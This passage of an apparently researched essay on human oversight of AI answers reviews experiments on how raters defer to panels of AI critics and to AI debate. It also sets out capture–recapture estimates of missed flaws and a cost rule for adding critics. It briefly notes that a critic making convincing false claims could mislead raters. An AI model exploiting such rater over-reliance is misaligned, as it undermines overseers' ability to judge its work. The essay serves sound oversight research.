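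The second opinions were also poor. The agreement rates imply that the three sets of peers were right on about 72%, 52% and 42% of the reviews, so the last set did worse than guessing. When a peer contradicted the model, the model was still right 74% of the time, almost the same as its usual 75%. People still followed the model less when a peer disagreed with it, whether or not the model was right. They did not follow it more when a peer agreed, contrary to what a simple account of conformity would predict.

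In a second experiment with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinions came from another AI model, although workers had written all of them. The label had no significant effect on how people used the advice. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions and rose significantly in none.

Half of the participants in the first experiment finished in under three minutes, although the 20 reviews contained at least 5,600 words. They can't have read the reviews properly. The results therefore apply to people who rely on the verdicts they see, as a hurried rater might, and apply less to raters who check.

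### Pressure or evidence

If people defer to the critics because disagreeing feels awkward, a developer could make the critics seem less like a group. If they defer because they take the critics' agreement as proof, the developer has to correct their view of how much that agreement proves.

*Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found more signs of awkwardness. About 90 people discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five chatbots. The chatbots presented the same scripted arguments in every group, so the groups differed mainly in the number of chatbots. When the chatbots disagreed with them, people who faced three moved 0.51 points towards the chatbots' view on a six-point scale, while people who faced one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five chatbots had no significantly greater effect than one, possibly because people resisted such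 obvious pressure.

The share of people who reported pressure to agree rose from 3% with one chatbot to 12% with three and 20% with five. But the share who found the opposing arguments convincing showed no trend (32%, 27% and 36%). Song and colleagues conclude that people did not see agreement among AIs as a sign of accuracy, perhaps because they assumed the chatbots all ran on the same system. The weaker effect of five chatbots may not hold generally, since in *The More, The Stronger?* (2025) five agents changed people's opinions of two paintings more than one agent.

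The effect of unanimous disagreement seems to depend on whether the question has a right answer. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people talk with three GPT-4o agents about one factual statement, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and one matter of preference, such as whether customers must always tip. In one group, all three agents opposed the participant. In another, one opposed and two agreed. On the factual statements, unanimous opposition changed opinions more than a single opponent did, by about 0.75 standard deviations at the end. On matters of preference, the groups did not differ. The opposing agents disagreed whether or not the participant was right, so a larger change in opinion was not necessarily an improvement.

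Some of Tsuchiya and Baba's participants likewise wrote that a majority of AIs seemed more likely to be correct. On average, participants rated the pressure they felt between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers also tested whether people who felt more pressure, or thought the AI more intelligent, switched more often, but only three of the 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Raters mostly judge matters of fact, so a rater who takes agreement as proof is probably a bigger worry than one who feels outnumbered.

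People do try to judge whether AI advisers are independent, but they use the wrong clues. In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a companion paper on the same experiment, Lee and Lee (2026) report that participants suspected coordination when agents sounded repetitive or scripted. Some dismissed the agents that supported them as "yes-men" and trusted the lone opponent more. But people can't tell from tone whether two models share training data. In a third group, the researchers programmed the two supportive agents to change sides one after the other. On factual statements, these participants ended up more confident than those who faced one steady opponent. Critics that discuss an answer until they agree could give a rater the same false impression of growing evidence.

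### Advisers that argue opposite sides

Disagreement may be more useful when each side has to respond to the other's arguments. In AI debate, two models defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged whether statements about COVID-19 were true. The study ran 448 debates, in which two AI advisers argued opposite sides, and 448 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued one side. People answered first, then could question the advisers over three rounds. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before, 60.0% after). Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, 22.9% of consultancy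 sessions ended with the person abandoning a right answer, compared with 8.6% of debates. People's confidence also matched their accuracy better after a debate.

The comparison depends heavily on how often the single adviser is wrong. The published figures imply that people were right 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued against it. If people responded the same way to a better adviser, they would have done as well with one that was right 70% of the time as they did with the debate, and better with a more accurate one. Debate is therefore most attractive when nobody knows how much to trust a critic.

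In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each person judged only one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The debate figures are consistent with 92 people, with 38 right before and 53 after. The rise is significant, but 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started 10 points lower, which left it more room to improve.

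Some tests of opposing arguments have gone less well. Raters in Jain and colleagues' study did not benefit from reading two written cases for opposite verdicts, and in Recchia and colleagues' study, arguments for both sides helped only on questions that the model got wrong. In the debates, by contrast, the models replied to each other, which may make a weak argument easier to spot.

Critics that list flaws give only the case against an answer, so a developer could add a model that defends the answer against each claim. The defender could rebut critic C's claim that the loan should compound by quoting the words "simple interest" from the user's question, but it would have nothing to quote against a claim that the £30 fee is missing. A fluent defender might persuade a rater to reject a true claim, so it should have to quote the question or the answer, or show a calculation.

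### From yes-or-no predictions to lists of claims

Agreement among critics should influence raters less when they can check the claim themselves, though no experiment has tested this directly. A participant who reads a defendant's profile cannot find out whether the defendant will reoffend, so the advisers' votes are a large part of the evidence and following them is sensible. If critics say that £110 a month comes from dividing by 12, a rater can do the division, and then it hardly matters how many critics said so. Agreement should have more influence when the claim is about an obscure software library, or is a verdict such as "this research plan is unlikely to work".

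Votes also differ in structure from critiques. If three of five advisers predict "yes", the other two have predicted "no", whereas a critic that doesn't report a flaw may never have considered it. To get that critic's view, a developer must ask it about the claimed flaw, and the critic may then simply agree with the claim.

Agreement is also stronger evidence of a real fault when critics write freely, because two critics rarely invent the same fault unless they are prone to the same mistake. The experiments with predictions may therefore understate how informative agreement is on a list of claims.

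### Showing or hiding the vote count

Hiding vote counts withholds useful information from a rater who has ten minutes to get through a list of claims. In *More Isn't Always Better*, accuracy on the reoffending and dating tasks rose after unanimous advice from three AI advisers, even though people sometimes followed panels that were wrong.

A count of how many critics made a claim doesn't show the rater whether those critics are independent. A count of one is also risky, because the rater may skip a claim that describes a hard-to-find flaw. A label such as "three runs of the same model" might help the rater give the count less weight. But people in Lu and colleagues' second experiment paid little attention to where an opinion came from, so a developer should test such labels before relying on them.

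Lee and Lee suggest delaying when people see that agents agree. This seems best for claims that the rater can check. The rater marks the claim true or false, then sees the count of critics that agree, and can look again if the two conflict. For claims that the rater can't check, the developer could replace the count with a measured rate, such as "claims that these critics agreed on were right 7 times out of 10 in our tests". That requires test answers similar to the ones the rater is judging.

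### Marking dissent

If one critic has examined a claim and rejected it, the display can show that objection, which gives the rater a reason to check the claim. With panels of five advisers, people who read four-to-one advice switched answers less than people who read unanimous advice, and their accuracy still improved.

In the film-review experiments, people trusted the model less after any objection, even one from peers who did worse than guessing. A rater might likewise dismiss a true claim because a weak critic disputed it. Marked objections should therefore include their reasons and come only from critics that have done well on test answers. Telling one critic to object to everything so that the panel never looks unanimous would also be a mistake, because the rater would soon learn to ignore that critic.

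The display should also distinguish critics that rejected the claim from critics that didn't mention it, because "two critics did not report this" sounds like a vote against the claim. When critics are closely split, raters need more than the vote count, since three-to-two advice lowered people's confidence without making them more accurate. Tsuchiya and Baba suggest setting out the conflicting reasons so that people can compare them easily.

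### One merged text or separate voices

Song and colleagues' chatbots changed more minds when three of them divided the arguments than when one presented them all. A rater who reads three critiques in turn could be swayed in the same way by a repeated claim. Merging the critiques into one list, with a single entry for each flaw, removes the impression of a crowd.

However, a single adviser can also be persuasive. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions, about half of the people gave up a right answer when one adviser argued against it. Merging critiques into one text can also hide a contradiction between critics. One compromise is to show the rater one entry per flaw and let them open the original claims behind it.

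Names and faces seem to matter less. Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers photographs, names and a conversational tone, which did not significantly change participants' accuracy or reliance. People on the dating task found these advisers more useful, but that isn't a good enough reason to present critics as people. Human-like wording may affect which claims a rater accepts. According to *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people resisted wording they thought an AI had written but adopted wording close to what the rest of the group was using.

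### Judging the answer first

A developer can ask raters for a provisional mark before showing them any critiques. Reading the whole answer without a list directing their attention may help raters notice a flaw that no critic reported. The provisional marks also record what each rater thought without help, so the developer can count how often the critiques led raters to abandon a correct judgement.

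Having people judge first is weak protection against over-reliance, though. People answered before seeing the advice in both Tsuchiya and Baba's and Rahman and colleagues' experiments, and many still gave up right answers. They also remained open to correction. When Rahman and colleagues' consultant correctly opposed a wrong answer, people changed their minds about 75% of the time. None of these experiments compared people who answered first with people who did not, so the benefit of answering first is unknown. On a long piece of code, it would also mean reviewing much of the work twice.

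Another option is to let raters ask for the critiques. In Lu and colleagues' third experiment, about 200 of the 336 participants could request a second opinion on each film review, but only a little over a third of those 200 ever did. Among participants whose peers usually agreed with the model, those who asked at least once followed it 47% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61% for similar people who could not ask. They did not reject it significantly more often when it was right. However, this comparison involves only 31 people, and they had chosen to ask.

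When critiques are shown only on request, the raters who need help most may not ask for it, because someone who is sure of a wrong judgement has no reason to. A developer could instead let raters mark each answer first, then always show them the critiques, and use the gap between the first and final marks to decide which answers a second rater should see.

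## Reading burden and when to stop adding critics

An extra critic takes up the rater's time even when it finds nothing new, because the rater has to read its claims to learn that. Merging, voting and checking all shorten the list of claims, but the developer still has to decide how long a list is worth reading. To do so, the developer needs to know how much time the rater spends on each claim and how many flaws the critics have yet to find.

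### What a claim costs

The rater first has to understand the claim and find the passage it concerns, which takes seconds for "the fee is missing" and longer for a paragraph about an unfamiliar software library. Checking the claim usually takes most of the time, from a single division to an hour with the code. False claims tend to take longest to check, and a rater who accepts one also ends up with a wrong rating.

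Critiques can also narrow a rater's attention. When given a list, the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study concentrated on the lines it mentioned and looked less widely for other faults. In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) cite similar evidence that reviewers with AI help report more minor issues but don't report a greater number of serious ones. They suggest, but don't test, that this help can draw attention towards easier problems.

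Under the earlier rule for lone claims, a claim with probability P of being true is worth showing if P × B > C. Here C is the number of minutes the rater needs to read and check the claim, and B is the most minutes of rater time the developer would spend to find the flaw. Checking 100 such claims takes 100 × C minutes and confirms 100 × P flaws on average, so finding each flaw takes C / P minutes. The claims are worth showing if C / P is less than B.

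B should cover only flaws that the rater would otherwise have missed. If the rater would have found half of the flaws the critics report alone, B is half as large.

False claims that the rater accepts make the condition stricter. Suppose the rater accepts a share a of the false claims, and each one does as much harm as a missed flaw:

P × B > C + (1 − P) × a × B

A claim that has a one-in-three chance of being true and takes three minutes to check is worth showing when B is above nine minutes, if the rater never accepts a false claim. If the rater accepts one in five false claims, B has to be above 15 minutes. If the rater accepts half of false claims, no value of B is high enough, because the rater accepts as many false claims as true ones.

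### Three critics at three minutes a claim

The earlier example had three independent critics, ten flaws and 20 possible false claims. The table assumes the rater spends three minutes on each claim, true or false.

| List | Claims | Minutes | Real flaws | Minutes per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critic alone | 9 | 27 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Union | 18.5 | 56 | 8.75 | 6.3 |
| Two of three | 7.1 | 21 | 5 | 4.2 |
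| Intersection | 1.4 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.4 |

The three minutes are an assumption. Jain and colleagues' raters took a little over four minutes to judge a single factual sentence, so three minutes is plausible for a factual claim but probably too little for a bug in unfamiliar code.

The union takes the rater 34 minutes longer than the two-of-three rule. All of the extra time goes to the 11.4 claims that only one critic made. These contain 3.75 real flaws, so the rater spends about nine extra minutes for each additional real flaw.

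One consideration is how else the time could be used. If a second rater without the list of critiques would find a new flaw every six minutes, the developer should hire the second rater. But the flaws that only one critic reports are mostly hard to find, so a second rater would probably miss them too.

Another factor is how the rating will be used. Spending nine minutes to catch a flaw is worthwhile in medical advice, or in a test that decides whether the developer releases a system. It seems too long for one of thousands of training comparisons, where a random miss makes little difference. But if every rater misses the same kind of hard flaw, training will not discourage that flaw, so the developer may want raters to check claims that only one critic makes on a sample of training answers.

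How much the rater needs to read also depends on the task. If the task is to mark an answer right or wrong, the rater can stop after confirming one serious flaw. A rater who starts with the claims that all three critics made will often need to check only one or two. Claims made by a single critic then matter only if none of the more widely shared claims holds up.

The share of flawed answers has the largest effect. If critics make false claims about clean answers at the same rate as about flawed ones, the rater spends 29 minutes checking the union's 9.8 false claims about a clean answer, compared with six minutes under the two-of-three rule. The time needed to find a flaw that only one critic reported rises from nine minutes to 15 if half of the answers are clean, and to 64 if nine in ten are.

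Shortening the check reduces the rater's time per flaw just as effectively as filtering. At half a minute per claim, the rater spends 1.5 minutes on each of those flaws. A claim that quotes the sentence and includes the calculation may therefore be worth showing when a bare assertion of the same flaw isn't.

A list can draw the rater's attention away from the flaws it omits, and a shorter list omits more. Suppose a rater working alone would find a quarter of the flaws, and that a list halves the rater's chance of finding any flaw it omits. The union omits only 1.25 flaws, so the rater would find about 0.16 fewer flaws on average. The two-of-three rule omits five, so the rater would find about 0.6 fewer. The size of this effect is a guess, but any narrowing of attention does more harm when the list omits more flaws.

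### How many automated comments people act on

Nobody appears to have timed raters on merged lists of different lengths. The closest field evidence comes from software developers, who have received automated review comments on their pull requests for several years.

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, compared 4,486 comments from four AI tools with 1,166 human comments in the same projects, using models to judge whether later code changes addressed each comment. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers and counted how many of the discussions project members marked as resolved.

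Three other figures come from companies. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) covers a review bot at one firm. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports on one week of use of a security reviewer that combines several prompts. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites an estimate for AutoCommenter, a Google tool that checks code against the company's written guidelines.

| Source | What counted as acting on a comment | Share of comments |
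|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | later code did at least part of what it asked | 0.9% to 19.2% by tool; 60% for human comments |
| *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* | the comment was resolved | near 40% |
| Cynthia and colleagues | someone marked the discussion as resolved | Codex 54.8%, Cursor 67.2%, Copilot 72.9% |
| *Automated Code Review In Practice* | developers accepted and implemented it | 73.8% |
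| *iCodeReviewer* | developers accepted it | 71% (Java) and 84% (C/C++) in one production line |

Much of this spread probably comes from the definitions. Marking a discussion as resolved takes one click, while Sun and colleagues required a change to the code. The tools they studied were also older, and some ran on GPT-3.5. Many of the tools' comments asked for nothing specific, including 40% of those from the most widely used tool.

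A comment's "resolved" status can be wrong in both directions. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that treats a comment as settled once the code it refers to changes. In artificial code histories, the rule marked the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still there. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions not marked as resolved and found that the developer had accepted the comment in 114 of them.

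Their data also give the best figure for how often people ignore comments. Only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply, so about 27% of all comments were neither resolved nor answered.

An unanswered comment isn't necessarily false. In the 470 discussions, developers called the comment incorrect 67 times, but 112 times they said the code was meant to work that way. Developers can also leave a true comment alone because the fix isn't worth the trouble. A rater doesn't have to fix anything, so ignoring a true claim about a serious flaw is a mistake. These shares are therefore a poor guide to how many claims a rater would reject, but they suggest people leave a good part of an automated list unanswered when nothing forces them to respond.

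### Whether long lists slow people down

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company about AI review comments. The table shows the share who encountered each problem at least half the time.

| Problem with AI review comments | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| They miss important issues | 54% |
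| They are too wordy or complex | 53% |
| They are nitpicks | 42% |
| There are too many | 39% |
| They are inaccurate | 35% |
| They are hard or slow to verify | 28% |
| They repeat each other | 16% |

Developers complained more often about long or trivial AI comments than about false ones. They complained least about repetition, which merging solves, though it would probably rank higher if several critics reviewed the same code without merging. Most developers (89%) said they check whether AI comments are valid, and only 4% said they mostly ignore them. But 46% often worried that their own review was too shallow after relying on AI.

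One developer in the study had set up a tool to show comments one at a time, because they couldn't stand having to "scroll back through 15 different things". Adding the same feature to a rating screen would take almost no work.

The evidence against long comments is weaker than the complaints suggest. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, comments that people didn't act on averaged 807 characters, compared with 617 for the rest, but the two groups overlapped so much that length hardly predicted the outcome. People acted more often on comments with a ready-made code change (75.5% against 64.6%). Sun and colleagues also found that concise comments with code snippets led to more changes. Comments on a specific block of code led to changes more often than comments on a whole file, which did so at most 4.2% of the time. A precise location and something to act on seem to matter more than brevity.

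Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, studied noise in whole reviews. Their sample included 281 pull requests reviewed only by AI tools. Developers merged 45.2% and abandoned 34.9% (98). In 60.2% of the abandoned pull requests, at most 30% of the comments concerned a serious or important problem. The cleanest reviews had one to three comments, but some short reviews were noisy too. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that noise contributes to abandonment, but they measured it only in abandoned pull requests, so the merged ones may have had just as much.

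In *Automated Code Review In Practice*, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the firm introduced the bot, although the trend differed between projects. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers of open-source projects who adopted GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who didn't. The adopters then handled about 14% more comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster with Copilot's review, though less so for larger changes. Those from automated accounts merged more slowly, but they were compared with all pull requests that had no Copilot review, so they may have been harder to merge anyway.

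Time to merge includes hours when nobody is reading, so it can't be used to estimate C. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents felt that AI had made their reviews faster, and 11% felt it had made them slower. But those who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, possibly because busy reviewers are more likely to use AI.

In a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, raters with eight critiques took only slightly longer per summary, which appears to contradict this. At three minutes a claim, checking eight claims would have added 24 minutes, so the raters either checked claims much faster or didn't check them all.

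Faster checking is plausible there. Each critique named one flaw in a short summary, and the raters had the source passage in front of them. They also saved some effort by copying a claim instead of thinking of one and typing it. In code review, by contrast, each comment may send the developer to another file. A list is quick to check when the rater already has in mind everything needed to judge it. Anyone using a figure for C, including the three minutes above, should first time raters on their own task.

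### Estimating the flaws nobody found

The developer can't tell from the time it takes to read a claim whether there is anything left to find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and checking what share of a second catch is marked. Software inspectors have long used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many defects remain, treating the defects one inspector finds as the marked fish.

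Suppose critic A finds a flaws, critic B finds b flaws, and they share m. B has then found the share m / a of A's flaws. If B is just as likely to find a flaw that A missed, B has found the same share of all N flaws, so b / N = m / a. This gives

N = a × b / m

In the loan example, each critic found two flaws, and one of those flaws was the same, so the estimate is 2 × 2 / 1 = 4. That is correct, since both critics missed a fourth flaw, the missing fee, but it is mostly luck. If both critics had found the same two flaws, the estimate would have been two, and if they had found none in common, the formula would have divided by zero. The method needs larger counts, so a developer should add up the counts over many answers.

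Song's experiment can test the formula because the number of planted errors, 150, is known. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. The formula therefore estimates a total of 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. A developer who trusted this estimate would think that the two critics had found 83% of the errors and missed 17, when they had found 57% and missed 65. Two reviews by Claude, which found 64 errors between them, give an even lower estimate of between 71 and 77, depending on which of Claude's runs was the second.

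The cause is that the two critics tend to miss the same flaws. If they had missed flaws independently, both would have found about 24 of the same flaws instead of 35. The extra overlap lowers the formula's estimate of how many flaws remain.

Critics' finds overlap more when some flaws are easier to find than others. In the earlier example with five easy and five hard flaws, two critics find five flaws each and share 4.1 on average, so the formula estimates a total of 5 × 5 / 4.1, or about 6.1 flaws. Together the critics have found 5.9, so almost none seem to be left, but about four hard flaws remain. The estimate also leaves out any flaw that no critic can see.

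False claims, by contrast, raise the estimate. Two critics rarely invent the same fault, so false claims add to a and b but hardly to m. For two critics from the three-critic example, counting every claim would give an estimate of about 25 flaws instead of ten. The developer should therefore count only confirmed flaws. Failing to match two descriptions of the same flaw also raises the estimate, because it lowers m.

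Gadrich and Katriel (2017), in *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, show how to do without matching. They use only the number of defects that each of two inspectors finds in each item. If the two counts tend to rise and fall together, the inspectors must be seeing many of the same defects. The estimate for the average number of defects per item is

(A's average count × B's average count) / covariance of the two counts

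where the covariance measures how closely the counts move together. In simulations with ten defects per item, the typical error was about 2.5 with 100 items and 1.0 with 500.

With this method the developer doesn't have to merge claims, but its accuracy depends on how flaws are distributed across items. Gadrich and Katriel assume a Poisson distribution, which results when flaws occur at random at a constant rate. If long answers have many flaws and short ones few, the counts vary together more than this assumption predicts, and the estimate comes out too low. The method would break down on Song's material, because every piece had the same number of planted errors (five).

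### How many inspectors the estimate needs

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (Kläs, Nakao and colleagues, 2008) describes how software teams use capture–recapture to decide whether to continue an inspection. A larger share of defects found by several inspectors, rather than just one, suggests that fewer defects remain. The paper gives four inspectors as the minimum for a suitable estimate.

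The figure of four comes from research on human inspectors, so four AI critics may not be enough. By the earlier formula for the effective number of judges, four critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.36, the average in *SynthAVE*, are equivalent to about two independent critics. Critics that write freely probably overlap less than judges that give verdicts, but a developer still can't assume that a fourth model adds as much as a fourth person would.

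More critics do allow a better formula. An estimator by the statistician Anne Chao gives a lower limit for the total when some animals, or flaws, are harder to catch than others. If n critics have found D flaws, of which f1 have exactly one finder and f2 have exactly two, the limit is

D + ((n − 1) / n) × f1² / (2 × f2)

In Tu and colleagues' audit of benchmark tasks, five models found 20 of the experts' 24 issues. Five of the 20 were each found by only one model, and four by exactly two. The formula estimates 22.5 issues in total (20 + 0.8 × 25 / 8), which is close to 24. With so few issues, the match could be chance, and the experts' list was incomplete.

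When data are scarce, Kläs and colleagues recommend combining data from past projects with expert judgement about what makes the current project different. A team can use this method to predict the number of defects present or the review's effectiveness, which multiply to give the number of defects the review finds. In their study of space software, the method's average error was 29.6%, compared with 76.5% for the best model that used data alone. A developer of a rating system can also measure effectiveness directly. If a panel finds 57% of the flaws in test answers, and raters confirm 85 flaws in new answers, about 150 are probably present. This avoids the independence assumption, but the test flaws have to be about as hard to find as natural ones.

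### A rule for adding critics

The rater's time per flaw found rises with each added critic, because later critics repeat more of what the list already contains. The figures below extend the three-critic example to five critics, using the union rule throughout and assuming three minutes per claim.

| Critic added | New real flaws | New false claims | Minutes per new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | 5.4 |
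| Second | 2.5 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Third | 1.25 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 0.6 | 2.0 | 12.8 |
| Fifth | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18.7 |

The developer should stop after the third critic if B is ten minutes, and after the fourth if B is 15 minutes. With real critics, the reading time per additional flaw found rises faster. If half of the flaws are easy and half are hard, the third critic takes about 20 minutes of reading per additional flaw. The small gain in *SWR-Bench* from merging ten reports instead of five fits this pattern.

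Real critics need measuring, which the developer can do in five steps.

1. Collect a sample of answers like the ones raters will judge, including clean ones in a realistic proportion. Start with the strongest critic.
2. Add one critic and merge its claims into the list. Have raters check only the new entries, and time them.
3. Divide the minutes by the number of new flaws that the raters confirm. If this price is above B, drop the critic.
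4. Before stopping, try a critic that differs in kind, such as one that has the user's question or can run code. Stop when that one also costs more than B.
5. Once at least four critics have reviewed the sample, estimate the flaws that remain. If many do, look for another kind of critic. If few seem to, stop adding critics like these.

In Song's results, GPT-5.4 found 29 planted errors beyond the 56 that Claude found. Judging by its average precision, it also made about 160 claims that matched no planted error, so each new error took about 19 minutes of the rater's time. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro brought two more errors and 85 to 105 unmatched claims, or more than two hours per error. These estimates are rough and probably too high, since some unmatched claims were real faults and others would have merged with claims already on the list. Even so, the third critic fails the test for almost any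 B.

In the same data, the capture–recapture estimate after two critics was 17 remaining errors, when 65 actually remained. Gemini 2.5 Pro finds between a quarter and 30% of errors, so the estimate implied that it would add four or five, and it added two. A prediction based on the true 65 would have been at least 16. The estimate was badly wrong about the number of errors left, but fairly close on how many another similar critic would find. A developer can therefore use it to decide when to stop adding similar critics, but a rater should never rely on it to conclude that an answer is clean.

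The rule also relies on noisy prices. A critic that finds two new flaws in a sample of 30 answers might find anywhere from almost none to about seven in another sample of the same size. The developer needs enough answers to see a dozen or more new flaws before trusting a price.

Raters can also confirm flaws that aren't real. A critic that makes false claims sound convincing will appear to find many flaws while adding little reading, so the rule would favor critics that cause over-reliance. Including in the sample some answers with known flaws and some known to have none would reveal this.

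The order in which critics are added affects the result, because a critic that looks useless when added fourth might have been useful if added second. Testing every order takes too much work, but it is easy to remove each critic in turn from the final panel and see which flaws only that critic found.

B is a judgement, so two developers with the same data can reasonably stop at different points. It is better to write B down before seeing the prices than to pick a value that justifies the panel already in use. The prices also go out of date. When a new model replaces the strongest critic, it may find most of what the second and third used to add, so the developer has to start again from the first step.
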